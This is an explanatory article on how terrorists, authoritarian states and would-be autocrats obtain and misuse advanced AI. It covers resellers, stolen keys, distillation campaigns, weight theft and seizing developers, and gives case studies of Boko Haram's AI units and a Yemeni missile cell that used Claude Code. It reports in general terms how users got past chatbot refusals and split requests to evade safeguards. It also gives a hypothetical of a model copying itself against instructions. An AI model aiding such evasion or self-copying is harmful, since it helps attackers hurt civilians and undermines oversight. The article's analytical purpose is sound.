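# Extremist and authoritarian misuse of advanced AI, and self-improving AI in their hands

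## The actors, the systems and the three kinds of possession

Extremist and authoritarian misuse of AI occurs when terrorists, repressive governments or people seeking unchecked power use artificial intelligence to attack, deceive or control others. It ranges from propaganda and phone surveillance to hacking, weapons and coups. Some of it already happens, with software that anyone can rent. Researchers have examined other parts only in tests and simulations, and the most serious possibilities, which involve AI systems that can build better AI systems, remain projections. Much depends on who the actor is and how firmly that actor controls the system. A government that owns the data centre has far more control than a person who sends questions to a company's chatbot.

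### The actors

Governments have never agreed on one legal definition of terrorism, but most definitions describe a terrorist group as an organisation outside the state that uses or threatens violence against civilians to frighten a wider public into political or religious change. The larger groups have money and can wait years for a result, but they usually lack technical skill, and any outside specialist they approach might inform on them. Their habits reflect this. According to *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), terrorists have tended to rely on firearms, blades and vehicles, although they have also taken up drones, virtual currencies and social media.

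A lone attacker acts without an organisation's direction, often with ideas borrowed from a movement and sometimes with a private grievance as well. Such a person has little money, no colleagues and rarely the patience for a project lasting several years. But nobody else can betray the plan, and an AI system capable in chemistry or programming could substitute for the missing colleagues.

In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the rulers, and courts, parliament and press cannot check them. The state has tax revenue, engineers and intelligence services, and can plan decades ahead. Its rulers mostly want to stay in power. They need AI that can listen to ten million phones at once, and rarely need it to explain how to tap one. They also have a country to lose, so other states can deter them in ways that do not work on a lone attacker.

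The would-be autocrat does not have unchecked power yet. They might be a general, the head of a company that owns the strongest AI, or an elected president who does not intend to face another election. They have ready access to money and expertise, but only through their office. The difficulty is that soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse orders, and a plot has to succeed before too many of them notice it.

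These categories overlap. The Islamic State began as an insurgent group and by 2014 was governing and taxing cities. States also arm militant groups, and could lend them software as easily as rifles.

### The systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by passing enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network on thousands of specialised chips, repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The trained weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

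Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, and engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training uses a great deal of it in one long run. Running the finished model takes additional compute for each answer, so a person with the weights and a few chips can run a few copies at once, while a company with a data centre can run a vast number.

Most people use only hosted models, which run on servers belonging to the developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and alter the weights. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released in November 2026 were all hosted, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Some cheaper models are released with open weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's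 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions one whose weights Baidu, another Chinese company, had just published.

Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests and let its provider detect and stop misuse. Developers train the refusals into the model's weights. The provider separately runs filters that screen requests and answers, and has staff who review suspicious accounts and close them. Someone who has the weights immediately avoids both the filters and the account reviews, and can train away the refusals with far less compute than the original training took. A provider can also sell the same model with different safeguards. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, for organisations that pass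 a verification programme.

Whether any of this matters in a given case depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the means it already has. Suppose that 5 in 100 untrained people could finish some dangerous task with a web search, and 8 in 100 could finish it with a web search and a chatbot. The uplift is 3 in 100, however much information the chatbot can provide. Uplift also varies with the actor. A clear explanation of laboratory technique might help a lone attacker a good deal and a state weapons institute not at all, while a tool that reads a million private messages an hour is far more useful to a state than to a lone attacker.

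### Using, holding and building

An actor can possess advanced AI by using someone else's model, by holding a copy of the weights, or by running a project that can build frontier models.

Using a model through its provider gives access to the newest systems on the day of release, at a price almost anyone can afford. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it returns. But the provider can read the requests, refuse them, and close the account, so the user has the capability only until the provider notices misuse and chooses to act.

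When someone has a copy of a model's weights, no company sees what they do with it, and once copies have spread, nobody can recall them. The holder still has to find chips to run the model. The copy also stays roughly as capable as it was when it was downloaded or stolen, apart from any improvements the holder can add, while its developers move on to the next model.

Only a frontier project can produce that next model, because training it takes electricity, data, very large numbers of chips, and engineers who know the many unpublished details of a training run. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware may be costly for an attacker to obtain, whereas software and scientific findings spread easily, and that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Because copying is cheap and hardware is expensive,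 many more actors can hold a model than can build one.

Lone attackers and most terrorist groups will therefore probably be users, or holders of open-weight models. A rich authoritarian state may run its own frontier project. A would-be autocrat might not have to obtain anything, if the office he or she holds already has authority over the project.

The gap between having a model and being able to build one grows if AI can take over the research. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. Each round could go faster than the last, unless other limits, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, slow it down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has begun.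 A thief with a capable enough copy of a model could also use it for research, but would still need the compute to test the ideas it produces and train a successor.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that an AI does what a harmful owner wants, while loss of control means that it doesn't do what its owner wants. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies very bad long-run outcomes, makes a similar distinction between "misuse risks", which come from human decisions, and "accident risks", which come from problems such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. For example, a secret police force misuses a model if it has the model search phone records and find the organisers of a protest. If the police set the same model to guard their network and it starts copying itself to outside computers against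 its instructions, they have lost control of it.

Much AI safety research aims to prevent loss of control, but success there does nothing to prevent misuse, because a perfectly obedient system would work as well for a dictator as for anyone else. Both dangers can also occur together. If a group works hurriedly and in secret with a model whose safeguards it has removed, it will probably be bad at judging whether the model still obeys.

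UNICRI and UNCCT use the word "misuse" more narrowly. For them, a terrorist sending messages on a messaging application is "use", a terrorist inciting violence on a platform whose terms forbid it is "misuse", and "malicious use" covers both. This distinction works for customers of someone else's service but fits governments poorly, because a ministry that runs its own surveillance model can set terms that allow what it does. The wider sense is therefore better for comparing terrorists with states.

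### How the concern developed

The idea that AI could improve AI is older than the worry about who would own it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the paper was not mainly a warning. His only proviso was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he did not say which people.

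The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to that question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if an intelligence explosion ran fast enough, the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Much of the book concerns machines with goals of their own, but the argument also applies to obedient machines, in which case whoever gives the orders gains the advantage.

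Brundage and colleagues considered nearer dangers. Their report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Their central argument was about labour. Someone who wants to trick people by email has had to choose between sending one crude message to millions and a careful message to a single person, because the careful one takes hours of skilled research. Software that does the research weakens that trade-off, so more people can attack, they can attack more often, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice, and attacks that investigators would struggle to trace. They thought that distance from the victim might make some people readier to attack. In politics, they feared the use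 of AI for surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, most of all in authoritarian states. They also considered how AI might combine with other technologies, such as the cheap hobby drones that had recently let the Islamic State attack from the air. AI that surpasses humans at everything was largely outside their scope, so they gave little attention to the possibility that Good had raised.

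Three years later the United Nations report covered terrorist use of AI. UNICRI and UNCCT surveyed 27 specialists from government, industry, universities and international bodies. Of these, 44% thought malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes "very likely", 56% thought it "somewhat likely", and none thought it unlikely. The specialists had come to a meeting to review the report, so their answers are weak evidence of how often such attacks would occur or how much damage they would do. Their reasons are more informative. They said that AI no longer required much money or expertise, and that criminals were renting out technical services to people who had neither. Defenders would have to prepare for many attacks at once, and even a failed attack would frighten people. Governments must also weigh civil liberties before they deploy AI, which terrorists are unlikely to do.

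Martin compares the threats from terrorists, dictators and wars, considering only catastrophes on the scale of human extinction or permanent tyranny. Martin rates war as the largest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. A stable totalitarian order that spreads across the world is rated nearly as severe but less plausible. "Decay", in which AI makes society fragile, is rated plausible but usually less severe, except when dangerous weapons reach small groups. Martin acknowledges that these ratings are rough and based on intuition. In the 2019 survey of researchers behind the overview, respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. The overview is more valuable for identifying a conflict between remedies. Surveillance strict enough to catch a few people with a terrible weapon may be necessary, but it may also outlast the emergency and end up serving a dictatorship.

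### Frontier systems in late 2026

The best AI systems now do some expert work that no human had managed, but do other work poorly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations devoted to computer-checked mathematics certified it a day later. No human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In security testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, available only to approved customers, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reported. Results in AI research are more mixed. OpenAI estimates that in October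 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at about double its earlier pace, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated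 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical still, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

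## How such groups obtain advanced AI

The developers of the strongest hosted models try to keep terrorists and hostile governments from using them. Such groups can still sign up under another name, download an open-weight model, train a copy of a hosted model on its answers, steal a model's weights, train their own model, or take over a company that has one. Getting more control over the system generally takes more money and skill. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who pays for the hardware can fully control one.

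### Accounts, resellers and stolen keys

Opening an account usually takes an email address and a payment card. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as an account operating from China, Russia or Iran, where it does not offer its models. People who would fail that check can go through resellers, usually called "transfer stations". The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, then pass their customers' requests through them. Other people steal an API key, a code that lets a program send requests at the key owner's expense. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, stole one victim's AI keys during a break-in and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

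Someone who gets in this way still faces the provider's safeguards, and may not reach its most dangerous capabilities. The misuse that Anthropic disclosed for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its stronger Fable and Mythos models came up in only one case, a distillation campaign. Anthropic may simply have missed other cases, but one episode suggests that strict safeguards do deter people. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Strict safeguards at one company therefore achieve less if a comparable model elsewhere is easier to misuse.

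Providers find large operations more easily than small ones. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs including subscriptions that run day and night and new accounts that hit their usage limit almost at once. A lone attacker who asks a few dozen questions a week shows none of these signs. A ban may also come too late. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

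Almost anyone, including a state, can use a company's hosted model, but a state that uses a foreign one reveals its secrets to that company. A state can also do this unknowingly. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer could not have used Claude openly, and the request showed Anthropic, an American company, whom the customer was watching.

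### Open-weight downloads and the lag behind the frontier

A group that runs an open-weight model itself avoids a provider's filters and account reviews. Downloading the model costs almost nothing, but running the largest ones is expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives a price of roughly $40,000 per H100, so the chips would cost about $720,000. Zhang also cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Most such groups would have to run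 a smaller model on their own computer, or rent chips or a ready-hosted copy. If they rent, they again have to deal with a company, although it may check its customers less carefully than Anthropic does.

Open-weight models, which such groups can download, trail the frontier by months, according to recent estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Zhang repeats an older Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The older and newer estimates may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

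A four-month lag means that the best open-weight models now score about as well as the best closed models did four months ago. The lag gives defenders a rough idea of how much warning they have. If a closed model has a new ability to break into computers and its developer restricts that ability to vetted customers, anyone may be able to download a comparable model only a few months later.

The average gap between open-weight and closed models can hide large differences between skills. In an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its frontier closed models. The gap can also be wider than the scores suggest, because a developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at real work. Comparisons of released models also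 leave out models that the leading companies use only internally.

How much capability a group lacks when it is a given number of months behind depends on how fast frontier models are improving. If they became twice as capable every four months, a group four months behind would have half the capability, but in a slow year the same lag would hardly matter. The lag could also grow suddenly, because it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away their best models.

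### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many tasks, records the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The most useful records include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. American developers now hide or summarise this reasoning to prevent such copying. According to Anthropic, one Chinese lab tried more than twelve thousand requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

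The method is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model. Anthropic objects to campaigns that are covert, unauthorised and very large, and it reported such campaigns by seven Chinese companies in September 2026. It published totals for five of them. The daily averages here are those totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
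|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic attributes the 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) quotes a letter with Anthropic's earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the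 151 million figure, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

The remaining two companies got their material less directly. SenseTime paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to save customers' prompts and the American models' responses.

These totals measure traffic, not how much ability the companies' models gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's were ordinary customer requests. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs.

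The US government supports the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it. Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and R1 was already public in early 2025, so GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy.

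US officials say that Moonshot used Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, but this is also disputed. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no good evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. According to ASCII.jp, Moonshot released a preview of K3 only 15 days after Fable came out. At Alibaba's peak rate, Moonshot could have collected tens of millions of answers in that time, but it would also have had to train on them before the release. Anthropic says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to the Opus models, which doesn't settle whether Moonshot used Fable to train K3.

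China's commerce ministry has given the fullest reply. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and said American developers have distilled Chinese models too. The charge of double standards has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. But defending distillation in general does not address the specific allegations about false identities and stolen cards.

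The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly. Moonshot had not commented on the Kimi K3 claim when ASCII.jp reported it in July.

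Distillation doesn't provide the original weights, and it requires a reasonably good model to train, the chips to train it on, and engineers who know how. A militant group might manage to teach a small model one narrow skill this way, but copying the broad abilities of a frontier model takes the resources of a large company or a state.

Terrorists could still benefit from models that others distill. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. Anthropic says its own experiments found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and outside researchers would need to repeat the experiments. If the finding is right, abilities can pass from an American model with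 safeguards to an open-weight model that anyone can download.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets every ability the developer held back from the public. Since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, anyone who stole its weights would have both. The thief would still have to write or obtain software to run the model efficiently.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have sorted potential thieves into five levels, which Zhang summarises. The first level is amateurs. The second is a single competent professional with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the world's most capable state hacking organisations, and the fifth covers the few operations to which those organisations give top priority. Developers can make theft harder by raising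 their security level, but protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop a determined intelligence service.

The size of a model file is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to stealing it. Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters break-in in which criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, nearly the size of a compressed copy of Kimi K3. However, a company's customer records are often easier to reach from the internet than its most valuable model should be.

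An insider can skip much of the hacking. An engineer with access to the weights could copy them out of conviction, for money or under threat, and a state is well placed to offer the money or make the threat. A lone extremist could realistically steal a frontier model only by first getting a job with such access. Google DeepMind argues in its safety framework, quoted by Zhang, that the modestly funded actors whom AI would help most with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A more capable thief could still give them access by selling the weights or posting them online.

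### Training a model

An actor that trains its own model decides what the model will refuse and does not have to hide its use from a provider. But it has to keep its chips and engineers together long enough to recover from failed attempts.

Cost alone would not exclude every terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, by the estimate Zhang uses. That is about twelve times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published as the training cost of V3. The American agencies call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, and OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. A cult would also have to recruit scarce specialists and buy a large number of chips without attracting attention. Even a large Chinese company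 may struggle to get the chips it wants. A White House official has alleged that Moonshot trained on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand.

For now, rich states and the companies they host can train frontier models. The resources required may fall, because the cost of training a model of a given ability has been falling and hosted models can do some of the engineers' work. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. A poorer state can also benefit greatly from small models trained for one job, such as recognising faces, which cost far less to train than frontier models.

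### Taking over a developer

Whoever controls a frontier AI company gets its weights, chips, staff and unreleased models together. A government might take control by legal order, nationalisation or threats, and an executive might take control from inside the company. A government may not have to seize a company formally if the managers expect to be punished for refusing its demands.

The main weakness of a plan to take control of a frontier AI company is its dependence on staff, who can resign, leak information or deliberately work badly. The data centres also need electricity and replacement parts, perhaps from abroad. Terrorist groups could not realistically hold such a company long enough to use it. For a would-be autocrat who already holds high office, however, taking control of a company may be the easiest way to obtain advanced AI, and it involves no theft that a security team would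 notice.

### Matching actors to routes

Companies have to consider who might misuse a model before they release it, but they mostly describe these actors vaguely. Zhang surveyed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The company Magic gave the most precise description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

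Zhang proposes a taxonomy that describes an actor by six attributes. Technical sophistication ranges from typing requests into a chatbot to inventing new methods, and prior knowledge of the dangerous field ranges from none to mastery. Organisational capacity ranges from one person or a tiny group to an institution of a hundred or more people. Infrastructure ranges from what anyone can buy to large permanent facilities. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Each attribute has four or five tiers, which gives 12,500 possible profiles.

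Safety tests should fit the people they are meant to represent. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, little money and several months to spare. This person already knows the basic science, so the test should recruit trained biologists and measure whether AI helps them with planning. Another is a gang of five criminals who have money and computing skill but know little about their targets, so the test should measure whether AI can supply that knowledge. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide the difference in what they need from AI.

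The scheme still needs work. Zhang describes the graduate as having little experience with AI beyond ordinary chatbots, but places them in the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own models. If even Zhang's own example is hard to place, two companies could easily classify the same actor differently. The tiers for money and time are based largely on past attackers who lacked today's AI, and there is little data at the expensive end. The scheme also leaves out motive, so a profile can describe what someone could do but not whether anyone like that wants to do it.

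Nobody has measured how likely each actor is to succeed by each route. The entries below are judgements from the costs and cases above.

| Actor | Accounts and resellers | Open-weight download | Distillation | Theft of weights | Training a model | Taking over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | Easy, but leaves records | Small models at home, large ones rented | One narrow skill at most | Only as an insider | Small models only | No |
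| Terrorist group | Easy, including through resellers | Yes; the largest models only if well funded | One narrow skill at most | Unlikely without an insider or a seller | Not at the frontier | No |
| Poorer authoritarian state | Yes, often through contractors | Yes, probably the main route | Limited by chips and engineers | Possible with a capable intelligence service | Small, specialised models | Unlikely; usually has no frontier company to seize |
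| Rich authoritarian state | Yes, but exposes secrets | Yes | Yes, through domestic companies | The most capable outside thief | Yes | Yes, at home, by law or threat |
| Would-be autocrat | Rarely needed | A fallback | Rarely needed | Possible through insiders | Only through an existing project | The main route |

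## What militant groups and lone attackers have done with AI

In the best-documented cases, militants and lone attackers got AI the easiest way, through an account with a commercial provider. For several years, most public evidence of how they used it concerned propaganda, because groups publish their propaganda and hide their planning. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Islamic State's Afghan branch has reportedly held AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. It made fake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on AI images and a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots. This is weak evidence that AI helps anyone fight. Better evidence came in 2026, from interviews with defectors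 in Nigeria and from an AI company's records of its own users.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria whose insurgency has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'atu Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati wal-Jihad (JAS). Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former Boko Haram members face to face and published the results in July 2026. She held the 57 interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). She had studied the group for almost a decade, but said that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building (Modern Ghana, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram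 use AI for acts of terror*).

Former members said that Islamic State operatives began teaching ISWAP to use AI in about 2023. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session at which foreign consultants coached dozens of fighters seated around a big screen. A former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. Another commander, quoted in Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, said the trainers came from Libya, France and Arab countries. They brought laptops, paid subscriptions and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that one session gathered 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. JAS had its own trainers, from other jihadist contacts.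 The lessons covered how to manage an account, phrase a request and get round a refusal.

Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people behind the front line. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to a commander or to the unit, whose members asked a chatbot and sent back advice. The units also trained commanders and, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad, managed accounts on several platforms. Under this arrangement, the group's AI skills can survive the death of any one member, but most fighters received the AI's advice second-hand and could not easily tell it apart from what the unit's members already knew.

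The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former members said they had helped the group to identify and repair captured weapons, make bombs more powerful, arm drones, keep plans secret, prepare raids and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One said the group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users found ways round the refusals, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, although they described only conventional uses of AI.

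In one episode, ISWAP fighters had to do much of the work themselves to turn a chatbot's answer into an attack. The army had dug trenches around its bases to stop the group's motorcycle assaults. The fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, so they gave a chatbot details of their machines and the distance, and it gave them steps to follow. Mechanics modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised over pits filled with broken glass and fire, according to The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, which reprints a New York Times article. Some of the practice jumps were fatal, but the defectors said the riders eventually jumped high enough to mount a successful attack. One former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, but in this case the group still learned by trial and error after getting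 the AI's advice.

The testimony is good evidence that both factions used AI, because people from rival organisations described similar training and units. It is much weaker evidence of how well the AI worked. Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report and found no platform records, forensic evidence or technical data linking the group to particular systems, and Juelich acknowledges that she could not independently corroborate several claims. Her interviewees were defectors recalling events from a year or more earlier, who might exaggerate their old group's skill or repeat rumours about what the AI unit did. One told her, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." That sounds more like boasting, since others remembered refusals and the claim could be true only if the group eventually got past every one.

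A larger difficulty is that AI arrived together with foreign instructors. An experienced Islamic State fighter who introduces AI may also teach what he knows about bombs and small-unit tactics. And a group that has just lost 60 men has reason to try smaller attacks even without using AI. Juelich does not claim to have separated these causes. According to HSToday, her study neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. However, ASIS International quotes a passage from the report about several AI improvements that together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have allowed. If that passage describes what Boko Haram did, it needs stronger evidence than former members' impressions.

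Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before she published. Anthropic replied that it builds its products to refuse requests about violence, attack planning and explosives, and OpenAI replied that its policies forbid such use. Neither company said in its reply whether the accounts existed. Google said its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". That is an argument against uplift, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the responses. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek answered the New York Times.

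Meta objected, fairly, that the research relied on older models. Most of the use that former members described dates from 2024, although Chow reports some as late as mid-2025. Newer models are better guarded, but they are also more capable, and in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had still obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

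### A weapons cell in Yemen

Interviews depend on what a group remembers about using AI, but a provider can directly see any use that passes through its servers. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described a cell in northern Yemen that had used Claude in three weapons programmes. These were for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

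The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

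The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, which cut off further help from Claude. As with the phone-monitoring platform in Mali, the ban did not disable what the users had already built, in this case an offline toolkit for simulating flights that needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software.

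Anthropic did not name the group. Press reports inferred that it was the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. Juelich also attributes the case to them in the extract of her article that Homeland Security Newswire printed. This is plausible, since few others in the area could run three missile programmes, but the inference rests mostly on location. If it is correct, the cell belonged to a movement that was firing ballistic missiles years before Claude existed. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The case is therefore evidence that AI can replace programmers in an existing weapons programme, but it is a poor guide to what a group starting from nothing could do.

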